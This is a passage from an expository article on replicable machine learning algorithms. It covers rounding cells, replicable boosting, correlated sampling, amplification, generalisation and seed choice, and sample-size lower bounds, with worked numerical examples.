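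The second scheme replaces the cubes with rounder cells called foams, which Guy Kindler, Ryan O'Donnell, Anup Rao and Avi Wigderson had devised for other purposes. Two vectors a distance s apart then land in different cells with probability at most about 6.3s, regardless of the dimension.

The shape of the cells matters because a short step is more likely to cross a boundary when there is more boundary. In the plane, squares and regular hexagons give equally accurate rounding if the farthest corners of each cell are 1 apart. A tiling of such squares has about 2.83 units of edge per unit of area, and a tiling of such hexagons has about 2.31, so a short step in a random direction is 18% less likely to cross an edge of the hexagonal tiling. Estimation error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the hexagons achieve the same replicability with a third fewer examples.

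The gap between cubes and the best possible cells widens with the dimension. *Replicability in High Dimensional Statistics* (Hopkins, Impagliazzo and colleagues, 2024) considers how to estimate the mean of an N-dimensional distribution. Cubes of diameter 1 have a boundary of order $N^{1.5}$ per unit of volume, while the best cells have one of order $N$. The sample size grows like $N^3$ with cubes and like $N^2$ with the best cells. The paper's algorithm rotates the space at random as well as shifting the grid. The difference between two estimates might otherwise point straight at the nearest boundary, but after the rotation only about $1/\sqrt{N}$ of its length typically lies in that direction.

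Hopkins and colleagues also prove a converse, that an algorithm replicable with few examples gives a good way to fill space with cells. For a fixed good seed, each possible mean leads to a canonical output, and the means that share a canonical output form a cell. The algorithm is unreliable near the edge of a cell because it cannot distinguish nearby means with the data it has. An algorithm that is replicable with few examples must therefore have cells with little edge.

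Nobody knows a fast way to compute with the best cells. Kindler and co-workers build a foam by adding random blobs in stages. Each stage uses a random position and a random height to determine a blob, then assigns any points in the blob that don't yet belong to a cell to cells. A given point lies in a given blob with probability $2^{-d}$, so in 30 dimensions covering that point takes about a billion stages on average. Computing with cubes takes almost no time but requires more data. For d = 10, θ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1, the formulas of Impagliazzo and colleagues give about 2 × 10¹⁴ examples with foams and 6 × 10¹⁵ with cubes.

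*Replicable Learning of Large-Margin Halfspaces* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) gave the first polynomial-time replicable learner for this problem whose sample size depends on the margin but not on the dimension d. The learner also improves on the 2022 learners in every other relevant parameter, and it returns a single halfspace, while the 2022 method has to combine many.

### Boosting and the alignment of the seed

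A learner with an advantage of only θ/4 is weak. Boosting makes it accurate by running it repeatedly, each time giving more weight to examples that earlier hypotheses misclassified, and then taking a majority vote of the hypotheses. The replicable version, rBoost, adapts a method by Rocco Servedio that limits the influence of any single example.

Every example starts with weight 1 and keeps it until the hypotheses so far have classified the example correctly often enough. After that, its weight shrinks with each further correct classification. In each round, rBoost draws fresh examples, keeps each one with probability equal to its weight (rejection sampling), and passes those it keeps to a replicable weak learner. It then updates the weights by a fixed formula and uses rSTAT to estimate the average weight over the distribution. rBoost stops once this average falls below the target error,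 which means few examples remain difficult.

If both runs of rBoost have found the same hypotheses up to some round, they use the same weights. Their weak learners then receive data from the same reweighted distribution and probably return the same next hypothesis. The runs can diverge in a round only if a rejection sampler runs out of examples, the weak learners disagree, or one run stops while the other continues. rBoost limits the probability of each of these events to ρ/(3T) per round, so over at most T rounds the probabilities add up to at most ρ.

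This argument assumes that both runs use the same random numbers for the same purpose. Rejection sampling can break this assumption, because the sampler uses one random number per example it looks at, and the number of examples it must look at depends on the data. Suppose all subroutines draw in turn from one global random number generator, and the sampler uses 5,000 numbers in one run and 5,012 in the other. The weak learner then starts from number 5,001 in the first run and number 5,013 in the second, so it places its rounding grid at unrelated offsets even though the runs share a seed.

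Impagliazzo and colleagues split the seed into fixed blocks of random numbers, one for each call of a subroutine. A call that needs fewer numbers than its block contains leaves the rest unused. This requires an upper limit on how many numbers each call can need. Where no limit is available, L subroutines can share the seed by taking positions in turn. The first takes positions 1, L + 1, 2L + 1 and so on, and the second takes positions 2, L + 2, 2L + 2 and so on, so no subroutine can use numbers reserved for another.

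The definition of replicability requires independent samples, but the two samplers share their random numbers, so the samples they pass on are not quite independent. The proof therefore compares each run with an imaginary third run whose sampler uses separate random numbers. Each real run differs from the third with probability at most the weak learner's ρ, so the two real runs differ from each other with probability at most twice that.

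The 2022 paper's sample bound for boosting is wrong. Let ε be the target error and γ the weak learner's advantage. The number of rounds T is of order 1/(εγ²). Each rSTAT check needs a replicability parameter of ρ/(3T), which requires on the order of T²/(ε²ρ²) examples, so T checks require on the order of T³/(ε²ρ²), or 1/(ρ²ε⁵γ⁶). The paper gave 1/(ρ²ε³γ²), which is the result of using ρ instead of ρ/(3T) in every check. Larsen, Mathiasen and Svendsen (2025) give the corrected bound in *Improved Replicable Boosting with Majority-of-Majorities* and report that the original authors acknowledged the error. The 2022 paper's totals for learning halfspaces depend on the old bound.

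Larsen and colleagues also found an algorithm that needs fewer examples. They run an improved rBoost only until its error is 1/16, treat the result as a single hypothesis and boost again on top of it, so the final answer is a majority vote over majority votes. The number of outer rounds grows only with ln(1/ε). They also replace rSTAT's estimate of the average weight with a check of whether the average is above or below a threshold z, where either answer is acceptable if the average is between z/2 and 2z. An average close to a small z has a small variance, so this check takes on the order of 1/(ρ²z) examples instead of 1/(ρ²z²). Up to logarithmic factors, the term that the 2022 paper got wrong falls to 1/(ρ²εγ³). For ε = γ = 0.1, that is ten million times smaller than the corrected figure.

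### Choosing the same hypothesis from similar lists

Grids and foams require outputs that lie in a space with distances, and filters that each look for one word have no natural layout of this kind. The toy spam learner instead puts the filters in random order. It was still far from replicable when the "prize" filter had 300 close rivals, because each rival had an error rate of 0.3% and so passed in only about half of the samples.

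A more lenient rule fixes this. Bun and colleagues describe a learner for finite classes that picks a random error threshold, then a random hypothesis whose error on the sample is at most that threshold. Suppose the threshold is 2% and the shared shuffle makes the random choice. Practically every close rival now has an error of at most 2% on both samples, so both teams return whichever of the 301 words comes first in the shuffle. The threshold must be random, like the cut-off for heavy hitters, because many hypotheses might have error rates close to any fixed value.

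In general, suppose the first team finds the hypotheses in a set A acceptable and the second team those in a set B. The first member of either set in the shuffled list is equally likely to be any member of their union. If it belongs to both sets, both teams return it; otherwise they return different hypotheses. They therefore disagree with probability

$$\frac{|A\cup B|-|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

*The Sample Complexity of Replicable Realizable PAC Learning* (2026) uses a shuffle in place of a grid. Each hypothesis consists of d intervals, and the learner estimates where each interval starts. Returning the estimated intervals directly would not be replicable, so the learner shuffles all the hypotheses and returns the first one close enough to its estimates.

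Correlated sampling extends this method to outputs with unequal probabilities. Suppose an algorithm chooses one of three filters at random, with probabilities P = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) on the first team's sample and Q = (0.45, 0.35, 0.2) on the second team's. The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any event. Here it is 0.05, because the first filter is 0.05 less likely under Q and no event's probability changes by more. If the teams choose independently, they pick the same filter with probability 0.5 × 0.45 + 0.3 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.37, so they disagree 63% of the time.

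With correlated sampling, the shared seed instead provides a sequence of pairs, each consisting of a random filter and a random number between 0 and 1. Each team goes through the pairs and stops at the first one whose number is below the probability its own distribution gives that filter. Suppose the sequence begins with (third filter, 0.81), (second filter, 0.33) and (first filter, 0.12). Both teams pass over the first pair. The second team stops at the second pair, since it gives the second filter a probability of 0.35. The first team gives that filter only 0.3, so it continues and stops at the third pair. The teams end up with different filters.

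This is a rare case. A team accepts each filter in proportion to its probability, so its final choice has the right distribution. At any given pair, at least one team stops with probability (0.5 + 0.35 + 0.2)/3 = 1.05/3, and both stop with probability (0.45 + 0.3 + 0.2)/3 = 0.95/3. When the first team to stop does so, the other therefore stops at the same pair with probability 0.95/1.05, and the final choices differ with probability at most

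$$1-\frac{0.95}{1.05}=\frac{2\cdot 0.05}{1.05}\approx 0.095 .$$

The exact figure is about 0.06, because the team that continues may still reach the same filter later. For two distributions at total variation distance t, the same argument shows that the choices differ with probability at most 2t/(1 + t). No method can reduce this probability below t.

Reusing the seed is not enough by itself. A common way to make a random choice is to divide the interval from 0 to 1 into segments whose lengths are the probabilities, then pick the segment that contains a randomly drawn number. Suppose one team chooses evenly among 100 filters, and the other evenly among the last 99 of them. The total variation distance between their distributions is only 0.01, but dropping the first filter shifts all the other segments, so the teams disagree half of the time even with the same number. With correlated sampling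 they disagree at most 2% of the time. *Strictly Replicable Realizable Learning* draws the same distinction for finite classes, where producing one correct output distribution is a weaker result than coupling all runs through one shared seed.

The method can be slow, because a team looks at as many pairs, on average, as there are possible outputs. That is three pairs with three filters, but $2^d$ pairs if the outputs are strings of d bits. The method also needs a finite set of outputs, as Kalavasis and colleagues point out. But it works for any randomised algorithm whose output distribution changes little from one sample to another, and Bun and colleagues use it to convert private algorithms into replicable ones.

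### From weak to strong replicability

Designers can use heavy hitters to turn a moderately replicable algorithm into a strongly replicable one, so they do not have to start with an algorithm that has a very small ρ.

Let A be an (η, ν)-replicable algorithm that uses m examples and gives a wrong answer with probability at most β, where η, ν and β are all below 1/2. So for most seeds, A has a canonical output that appears with probability at least 1 − η. Impagliazzo and colleagues construct a new algorithm that uses the shared seed to draw k = 3 log₂(1/β) seeds for A. It runs A with the first seed many times, each time on m fresh examples, and then applies rHeavyHitters to the outputs with a random cut-off between 1/2 and 1 − η. If rHeavyHitters finds a heavy hitter, the algorithm returns that output and stops. Otherwise, it moves on to the next seed.

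For η = 0.1, the cut-off lies between 0.5 and 0.9. A seed always passes if its most common output appears 95% of the time, and always fails if no output appears more than 50% of the time. If the most common output appears 70% of the time, the result depends on the cut-off, which the two teams share, so they almost always reach the same decision. rHeavyHitters runs with replicability ρ/k in each of at most k rounds, so the two teams return different outputs with probability at most ρ.

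The new algorithm remains accurate after the selection. If a seed's majority output is wrong, A errs more than half of the time with that seed. Since A errs with probability at most β overall, fewer than a 2β fraction of seeds have a wrong majority output. The probability that no seed yields a heavy hitter is at most about (3/4)ᵏ, which is below β. The new algorithm therefore errs with total probability of order β + ρ.

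The price follows from the construction. With replicability ρ/k, each call of rHeavyHitters takes on the order of (k/ρ)² outputs, there are up to k calls, and every output uses m examples. Up to smaller logarithmic factors, the total is

$$m'\;\approx\;\frac{m\,\log^3(1/\beta)}{\rho^2\,(1/2-\eta)^2}.$$

The new algorithm needs on the order of a million times as many examples as A to reach ρ = 0.001, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

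An algorithm whose replicability parameter is below 1/4 by some fixed amount is also (η, ν)-replicable for some η and ν below 1/2, so the construction applies to it. With a single close rival, the spam learner's ρ is 1/4, just outside the theorem's range, but the method still works on that distribution. Shuffles that put "prize" first pass and those that put "claim" first almost always fail, so both teams nearly always return "prize". With 300 rivals, hardly any shuffle produces one output much more than half of the time, so both teams run through all their seeds and usually return nothing. Amplification can only strengthen an existing majority, so here the learner itself has to change, for example by adopting the random error threshold.

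Amplification lets researchers design an algorithm for a constant ρ, such as 0.01, and reach smaller values with a standard final step. *The Cost of Replicability in Active Learning* (2024) does this for learners that choose which examples to have labelled. It runs its learner with about log(1/ρ) different seeds and then applies rHeavyHitters. The runs share the same samples, which reduces the number of labels needed.

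Hopkins and colleagues lower the average cost by letting the algorithm stop early. Consider a coin and a random threshold between 1/3 and 2/3, where the task is to decide on which side of the threshold the coin's bias lies. If the two are a distance x apart, about 1/x² tosses are enough. A fixed sample size has to allow for distances as small as ρ and therefore takes about 1/ρ² tosses every time. Their algorithm draws larger and larger samples until its estimate is clearly on one side. The distance x is roughly uniform, so the average number of tosses is about

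$$\int_{\rho}^{1/3}\frac{dx}{x^2}\;\approx\;\frac{1}{\rho}.$$

Two runs may stop at different times and still agree, because each stops only when it has almost certainly found the correct side of the threshold. The same method works for finding heavy hitters. Amplification, which makes any replicable algorithm more replicable, relies on finding heavy hitters, so with this method it needs only order 1/ρ examples in expectation. Runs in which the threshold lands very close to the true value still need on the order of 1/ρ² examples.

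## What the guarantee gives and what it does not

A replicable algorithm's output depends on the distribution and the seed, and hardly at all on which examples are in the sample. Several useful properties follow from this.

### Generalisation

A filter usually has a lower error rate on its training sample than on new emails. If a filter is fixed before the sample is drawn, then by Hoeffding's inequality its error rate on n emails falls more than ε below its true risk with probability at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. The inequality does not apply to a trained filter's error rate on its training sample, because training picks the filter to fit that sample.

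Impagliazzo and colleagues get round this with a substitution. Let h be the filter that the algorithm returns on the sample S with seed r. Imagine a second run with the same seed on an independent sample S₂, and call its output h₂. This filter depends on S₂ and r but not on S, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to its error rate on S. By replicability, h₂ equals h except with probability ρ. Setting $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}=\delta$ and adding the two failure probabilities gives, with probability at least 1 − ρ − δ,

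$$\text{risk}(h)\;\le\;\text{empirical risk}_S(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

S₂ exists only in the proof, so nobody has to collect it. With n = 10,000, δ = 0.01 and ρ = 0.05, the true risk exceeds the empirical risk by at most about 0.015 with probability at least 0.94. More data shrinks the margin, but at ρ = 0.05 the bound never gives more than 95% confidence.

The formula does not depend on the number of candidate filters, so the margin from replicability stays at 0.015 however many there are. The usual argument for a finite class applies Hoeffding's inequality to every candidate at once, and its margin grows with the class. For 1,000 one-word filters at δ = 0.01, that margin is 0.024. The size of the class still matters because it affects how many examples the algorithm needs to be replicable.

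The bound limits the gap between two error rates, but both may be high, as with a program that always returns the "prize" filter. Systematic mistakes in the labels are harder to notice. If everyone who labels emails marks newsletters as spam, the mistake is part of the distribution. Two teams will then learn the same wrong rule, and their measured risk will be low because the labels they test against contain the same mistake.

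### Many questions, one sample

Analysts usually decide what to compute next after seeing a result, then compute it on the same data. Bun and colleagues warn that a classifier that generalises well can still encode details of its training sample in its low-order bits, and that a later step can exploit those details.

Two statistical queries, answered with exact sample averages, are enough to produce a badly wrong estimate. The first assigns every possible email its own number between 0 and 1, chosen so that the average, written to enough decimal places, reveals exactly which emails are in the sample. The second estimates the share of all emails that are among those in the sample. The sample average is 1, although the true share is close to 0. The replicable procedure rSTAT would prevent this by rounding its answer to the first query. With the cell width of 0.093 from the earlier example,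 that answer is one of about a dozen midpoints and reveals almost nothing about individual emails.

Impagliazzo and colleagues prove a general version. In their setting, an analyst asks m queries, each of which may depend on the earlier answers, and a ρ-replicable procedure answers each query using a separate part of the seed. The record of queries and answers has one distribution when every query gets a fresh sample and another when all the queries share one sample. The total variation distance between these distributions is at most (m − 1)ρ.

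The proof, known as a hybrid argument, moves from one situation to the other in small steps. Take three queries and independent samples S₁, S₂ and S₃, and write down which sample answers each query:

$$(S_1,S_2,S_3)\;\to\;(S_1,S_3,S_3)\;\to\;(S_3,S_3,S_3).$$

The first step changes only the sample used for the second answer. Both processes have the same first query and answer, so they ask the same second query, which the analyst chose without any information about S₂ or S₃. Replicability therefore makes the second answers equal except with probability ρ. If they are equal, both processes ask the same third query on S₃ and get the same answer. The next step changes only the sample used for the first answer. Again, the first answers agree except with probability ρ, and if they agree, the rest of the record is the same. The probabilities of disagreement add up to 2ρ for three queries and (m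 − 1)ρ for m queries.

With 20 queries at ρ = 0.001, the distance is at most 0.019. If the analysis has a 1% chance of misleading its author when each query uses a fresh sample, it has at most a 2.9% chance when all the queries reuse a single sample.

However, data reuse alone is a poor reason to use a replicable algorithm. Suppose the 20 queries have tolerance 0.05 and the distance should be at most 0.1. Each query then needs ρ ≈ 0.0053, and with a failure probability of 0.0005 per query, the rSTAT formula gives a sample size of about 92 million emails. Using ordinary averages, with a separate sample for each query, would take about 33,000 emails in total. At a fixed tolerance, n examples are enough for on the order of √n queries by this lemma, and on the order of n queries if the data is split.

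Other randomised methods do far better than either. Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?*, put the limit for computationally efficient mechanisms at about n² adaptive queries. They also prove that an analyst with unlimited computing power can force any deterministic mechanism to fail after n queries, up to logarithmic factors. Randomness is therefore necessary here, as it is for replicability.

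The lemma is more useful to someone who wants a replicable analysis anyway. Such an analysis already answers each of its m queries with replicability ρ/m, and the same setting also keeps the effect of data reuse below ρ. But a long chain of queries needs many examples. *Replicable Composition* (2026) considers k problems posed one after another, each with fresh samples and possibly depending on earlier outputs. If one problem takes n examples, staying replicable over all k rounds takes on the order of nk². For problems that do not depend on earlier outputs, about nk is enough.

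### Measuring ρ by running the program

Anyone with enough data can estimate how often two runs disagree without understanding the algorithm. The tester draws two fresh samples and a fresh seed, runs the program on both samples with that seed, records whether the outputs are equal, and repeats. If the probability of disagreement is ρ, then 300 independent pairs show no disagreement with probability $(1-\rho)^{300}$. This falls below 5% once ρ exceeds

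$$1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.0099 ,$$

so 300 matching pairs bound ρ by about 0.01 at 95% confidence. A single disagreement raises the bound to about 0.016. Even a good algorithm can miss the target: if the true value is 0.002, all 300 pairs match only 55% of the time.

The seed must be new for each pair of runs. Otherwise the test measures agreement under one particular seed, which may be unusually good or bad. The samples must be new for every run, so 300 pairs of rSTAT runs at 193,000 emails per run require 116 million emails.

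A result about a related property suggests that resampling the same data, instead of collecting more, would not help. Kim and Barber (2021), in *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability*, call an algorithm stable if removing one training example rarely changes a prediction by more than ε, with the same seed in both fits. The simplest test splits the data into separate datasets and counts how many times the prediction changes by more than ε. When passing requires a count of zero, essentially no other test that is valid for every algorithm and distribution does better, even if it resamples or simulates data. This is because an algorithm might behave well until some rare data point appears, and a tester whose data do not contain that point cannot rule this out. A program could violate replicability in the same way.

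A test result also holds only for the distribution that supplied the samples. Gaussian elimination, which finds the hidden positions of a parity, would easily pass a test on uniformly random strings. But if one of the hidden positions holds a 1 in only one string in a thousand, and each team draws 700 strings, about half of the teams will see no 1 in that position and cannot tell whether it belongs to the hidden set. If the program leaves out undetermined positions, two teams will disagree about half the time.

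Only a proof can establish replicability for all distributions, but it applies to the algorithm on paper, not to its implementation. Impagliazzo and colleagues point out that implementations of differentially private algorithms can leak information because of coding errors or because real computers violate an assumption of the proof, and that such leaks are hard to detect from outside. They consider efficient testing an advantage of replicability. If a programmer lets all the subroutines of a boosting algorithm draw from one global random number generator, the proof is still correct, but the same subroutine can get different random numbers in different runs, and testing soon reveals the problem.

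### What a second team learns from a rerun

In Bun and colleagues' description of verification, the first team shares its analysis process and random choices, and the second team performs the same analysis on fresh data. The second team also needs the sample size and all other settings, and it must be able to draw from the same distribution. It does not need the first team's data, which helps when the emails are confidential.

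If the first team's description is accurate, the original run and the rerun give different outputs with probability at most ρ. A mismatch therefore works like a significance test at level ρ. It is evidence against the description as a whole, which covers the code, the seed, the common distribution and the independence of the examples. Suppose that one published analysis in ten departs from its description and that such an analysis always produces a mismatch when rerun. At ρ = 0.01, at least 92% of mismatches then come from faulty descriptions. At ρ = 0.25, the share could be as low as 31%, so a mismatch would be weak evidence of a faulty description.

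A mismatch does not show which part of the description is wrong, but further runs with the same seed on fresh samples can narrow it down. If those runs agree with one another but not with the published filter, the filter is the likely source of the mismatch. If the runs keep disagreeing with one another, either the seed is bad for this distribution or the program is not replicable on it.

A match is evidence that the published filter came from the stated procedure, and that nobody picked it by hand or fitted it to peculiarities of one sample. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely a match would have been otherwise. A program that ignores its data always produces a match, so the match is not evidence about the data.

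The second team can check the filter's accuracy without replicability by running the published filter on its own emails and counting the errors. Hoeffding's inequality applies directly because those emails had no part in choosing the filter. The team reruns the algorithm to check where the filter came from.

### Data from another source

The definition promises nothing if the two samples come from different distributions, but for close distributions some of the guarantee survives. Let t be the total variation distance between them. Bun and colleagues show that two runs on m examples each agree with probability at least

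$$(1-t)^{2m}(1-\rho).$$

(The printed bound has ρ in place of 1 − ρ. This must be a slip, because it would contradict the definition at t = 0.) One can draw an example from either distribution by sampling from a common part with probability 1 − t and from a part specific to that distribution otherwise. With probability $(1-t)^{2m}$, all 2m examples come from the common part, so both samples are i.i.d. from a single distribution and the ordinary guarantee applies.

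For t = 0.0001, m = 1,000 and ρ = 0.01, the bound is 0.81. Replacing only the second sample with one from the first distribution gives a better bound. The original second sample and its replacement can be drawn so that they are equal with probability $(1-t)^m$, so the runs agree with probability at least $(1-t)^m-\rho$, which is 0.89 here.

Neither bound is useful for large samples. With rSTAT's 193,000 examples and a shift of t = 0.0001, both are practically zero. Yet this shift adds only about 0.1 percentage points to the probability of disagreement, because it moves the true average by at most 0.0001 and the grid lines are 0.093 apart.

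Larger shifts can make the two teams' answers differ. If "prize" appears in 30% of one team's emails and 35% of the other's, a grid line separates the two averages with probability 0.05/0.093, or 54%. Each team's answer may still be accurate for its own mail, so a mismatch doesn't necessarily mean that either team made an error.

Dependence between examples can also make runs disagree more often, even when the distribution is the same. Suppose emails arrive in batches of 1,000 near-copies. A sample of 193,000 emails then contains only 193 independent batches, and the standard error of the share that contains "prize" rises from 0.001 to 0.033. Two runs of rSTAT then disagree about 39% of the time, although the guarantee for i.i.d. data limits disagreement to 10%.

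*Replicable Online Learning* (Ahmadi, Bhandari and Blum, 2024) uses a separate definition for problems that inherently involve change, such as recommending a stock every day. An adversary fixes a sequence of distributions, one for each time step. Two runs on independent draws from that sequence must take the same actions at every step, with probability at least 1 − ρ. The paper's algorithms divide time into blocks, change their action only between blocks, and for some problems round the accumulated costs to a randomly placed grid. The distribution may change over time, but it must change in the same way for both runs, so this definition also gives no guarantee to a team whose market develops differently.

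### Another seed

Two teams that use different seeds have no reason to expect equal outputs, even when both are accurate. In rSTAT, for example, the two teams' rounding grids have unrelated offsets.

Learners generally still need a shared seed even when their outputs don't have to be exactly equal. Hopkins and colleagues consider learners whose two hypotheses only have to agree on half of the distribution, with probability 0.99. If the hypothesis class can label some pair of points in all four possible ways, no deterministic learner with low error meets even this weaker requirement.

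A team worried about its choice of seed can instead make its result insensitive to that choice. Williams and Schuler (2026), in *Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine learning based estimation*, hold the data fixed and vary the seed, the reverse of what the ρ-replicability formula does. They call an algorithm seed stable if two random seeds give predictions that differ by ε or more with probability at most δ. Averaging many models, each trained on a random part of the data with its own seed, achieves this for any algorithm with bounded predictions. For a single prediction between 0 and 1, with ε = δ = 0.1, 320 models are enough in the worst case. The predictions are then close but not identical, and the guarantee does not extend to new data.

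### Choosing the seed after seeing the data

Suppose the first team wants to report that "prize" is common, so it breaks the rule that the seed must be independent of the data. It runs rSTAT on its sample with 1,000 seeds and publishes the seed that gives the highest answer. That seed puts a grid line just below the team's estimate, so the answer is about 0.346 when the true share is 0.30. A second team using the same seed gets an estimate below that line about 47% of the time, and then reports about 0.254. With a seed drawn independently of the data, the teams would disagree only about 1.3% of the time, within the guaranteed maximum of 10%.

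Trying only a few seeds weakens the guarantee by a limited amount. If the team draws K seeds at random and then chooses one by any rule, the probability that two samples lead to different outputs under at least one of the K seeds is at most Kρ. With five seeds at ρ = 0.01, a second team still gets the published output with probability at least 0.95.

Replicability does not stop a team from choosing its result by trying different seeds. For example, a replicable test of a fair coin might answer "heads" if the share of heads exceeds a random threshold between 0.4 and 0.6. Half of the seeds lead to "heads" and half to "tails", and either answer is acceptable. A team that prefers "heads" needs only a few tries to find a seed with a low threshold, say 0.42. Every later team that uses this seed on enough tosses will also get "heads", so a rerun cannot reveal that the first team chose the result.

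Some algorithms at least stay accurate when a team chooses the seed. The main learner in *Strictly Replicable Realizable Learning* returns only hypotheses that make fewer than a fixed number of errors on the sample. Its accuracy guarantee therefore holds for all seeds at once, so a team that searches through seeds can only pick among accurate hypotheses.

Ordinary machine learning has the same problem. Williams and Schuler imagine a statistician in a drug trial who finds no effect, reruns the analysis on the same data with a new seed, gets a significant result, and submits it. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured how much reporting the best seed inflates AUC, a measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Across 1,965 datasets, choosing the best of 10 seeds raised the AUC of random forests by 0.016 on average, and choosing the best of 100 raised it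 by 0.026. Logistic regression gained nothing because its result did not depend on the seed. In a separate experiment with the best of 10 seeds, the gain fell from 0.137 with 50 rows of data to 0.005 with 10,000.

Choosing a seed is not always dishonest. *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) treats the seed as one more setting to tune and considers it safe to choose the one that does best on validation data. The score on separate test data remains valid, but a second team with its own validation data may well choose a different seed. To keep replicability, the algorithm must choose the seed in a replicable way, as in the amplification method described earlier.

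The simplest remedy is to fix the seed publicly before anyone collects data. Both samples are then independent of the seed, and the original guarantee applies. The seed should also be random, because the guarantee is an average over seeds. A team that always uses 42 chooses it without looking at the sample, but 42 may be a bad seed for this distribution. A team with earlier data from the same source could also pick a convenient seed in advance. A public lottery draw, held after the team registers its analysis and before it collects the sample, prevents both problems. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) likewise requires a truly random seed for private learning.

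Teams should not reuse a published seed for every later analysis, because the definition requires the distribution to be fixed before the seed is drawn. Once the offset of a grid is public, a spammer who controls how often "prize" appears can move that frequency onto a grid line, and two honest teams will then disagree about half of the time. Drawing a new seed after the distribution is fixed restores the bound.

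## The cost in data and computation

Replicability requires more data, and for many problems halving ρ quadruples the number of examples needed. Even for a problem involving a single coin, no algorithm with a fixed sample size can avoid this increase.

### Which way a coin leans

A coin lands heads with probability either 1/2 + τ or 1/2 − τ, and an algorithm must toss it to determine which, with error probability at most δ. Without replicability, this takes on the order of log(1/δ)/τ² tosses. For τ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, a majority vote over 231 tosses is enough. A ρ-replicable algorithm must also answer consistently for every bias in between. Impagliazzo and colleagues prove that it therefore needs on the order of 1/(τ²ρ²) tosses, even if δ is as large as 1/16. Their proof assumes that τ is below 1/4 and ρ is below 1/16.

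The proof begins by fixing a good seed. The coin's bias p is drawn uniformly between 1/2 − τ and 1/2 + τ. Averaged over seeds, the algorithm errs with probability at most 1/16 on each of the two extreme coins (p = 1/2 ± τ), and two runs disagree on the random coin with probability at most ρ. By Markov's inequality, each of these three probabilities exceeds four times its bound for fewer than a quarter of the seeds, so there is at least one seed for which none of them does. With that seed, the algorithm errs with probability at most 1/4 on each extreme coin, and two runs disagree on the random coin with probability at most 4ρ.

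Next comes a bound on how fast the algorithm can change its mind. Let Acc(p) be the probability that it answers "heads" with this seed on a coin of bias p, and let $a_j$ be the share of toss sequences with j heads that lead to that answer. Write $B_p(j)$ for the probability that m tosses of this coin show exactly j heads. Then Acc(p) is the sum of $a_j B_p(j)$ over all j. The derivative of $B_p(j)$ with respect to p is $B_p(j)$ times (j − mp)/(p(1 − p)), so the slope of Acc is

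$$\mathrm{Acc}'(p)=\sum_{j=0}^{m}\frac{j-mp}{p(1-p)}\,B_p(j)\,a_j .$$

Every $a_j$ is at most 1, and 1/(p(1 − p)) is below 6 for biases between 1/4 and 3/4. The slope is therefore at most six times the average distance between the number of heads and its mean mp. This average is at most the standard deviation, which is at most √m/2, so the slope is at most 3√m. A change in bias much smaller than 1/√m therefore has little effect on the answer, because the distribution of the tosses barely changes.

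Acc(p) must nevertheless climb from at most 1/4 to at least 3/4. On the way from 1/3 to 2/3 it crosses a band of biases at least (1/3)/(3√m) = 1/(9√m) wide. For a coin in this band, two runs disagree with probability 2·Acc(p)·(1 − Acc(p)), which is at least 4/9. The whole range of biases is 2τ wide, so the random coin falls in the band with probability at least 1/(18τ√m). Hence

$$4\rho\;\ge\;\frac49\cdot\frac{1}{18\,\tau\sqrt m},\qquad\text{so}\qquad m\;\ge\;\frac{1}{(162\,\tau\rho)^2}.$$

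The bound's constant is very loose. For τ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.01, the bound is only 38 tosses, fewer than accuracy alone requires. But the bound grows at the right rate. Suppose the algorithm compares the share of heads with a random threshold between 0.45 and 0.55, and both runs use the same threshold. On a fair coin, two runs of 318,000 tosses each disagree about 1% of the time. Halving that to 0.5% takes 1.27 million tosses each, about four times as many.

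The same bound applies to statistical queries, because anyone with a replicable answer of tolerance below τ can solve the coin problem by comparing that answer with 1/2. The procedure rSTAT is therefore close to optimal for a fixed sample size.

Requiring near-certain accuracy adds to the number of tosses needed for replicability instead of multiplying it. *On the Structure of Replicable Hypothesis Testers* (Aamand, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) solves the coin problem with on the order of log(1/δ)/τ² + 1/(τ²ρ²) tosses, where earlier bounds had the product log(1/δ)/(τ²ρ²). For τ = ρ = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁹, and ignoring constants, that is about 12,000 tosses instead of 207,000.

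Coins also describe ordinary significance tests. Suppose a scientist repeats an experiment many times and notes how often the p-value is below 0.05. If there is no effect, this happens 5% of the time; if there is one, it happens more often, say 30% of the time. Hopkins and colleagues treat the choice between a rate of at most p₀ and a rate of at least q₀ as a coin problem, and find that a replicable decision takes about

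$$\frac{q_0}{(q_0-p_0)^2\rho^2}$$

repetitions in the worst case. A scientist who may stop early saves a factor of 1/ρ on average. For p₀ = 0.05, q₀ = 0.3 and ρ = 0.01, the formulas give 48,000 repetitions in the worst case and 480 on average, without constants and logarithmic factors.

### Estimating many quantities at once

An epidemiologist may want replicable estimates of the rates of N diseases from one group of patients, each tested for every disease. Running rSTAT separately for each disease requires replicability ρ/N per disease, which takes on the order of N²/(ε²ρ²) patients for estimates within ε. Hopkins and colleagues round all N estimates jointly, as a point in N-dimensional space, and need only about N/(ε²ρ²) patients. They prove that no method with a fixed sample size can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. With 100 diseases, ε = 0.05 and ρ = 0.1, joint rounding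 reduces the number of patients from 400 million to 4 million, again ignoring constant factors.

A rough calculation explains why the dimension matters at all. Two runs disagree when a cell boundary separates their estimates, and in high dimensions nearly everything is close to a boundary. The outer 1% of the radius of a 100-dimensional ball, for example, contains 63% of its volume. In general, about a fraction Nt/R of an N-dimensional ball of radius R lies within a small distance t of its surface. With n examples, the estimate moves by about 1/√n in the direction of the nearest boundary, so two runs disagree with probability of order N/(R√n). Keeping this below ρ requires

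$$n\;\approx\;\frac{N^2}{R^2\rho^2}.$$

If the vector of estimates must be within Euclidean distance ε of the truth, then R is about ε and n is about N²/(ε²ρ²), the rate Hopkins and colleagues prove. Without replicability, N/ε² examples are enough. If instead each estimate may be off by ε, the cells can have radius √N·ε, and the formula gives the epidemiologist's N/(ε²ρ²). For N = 1, the formula gives the rate for the coin.

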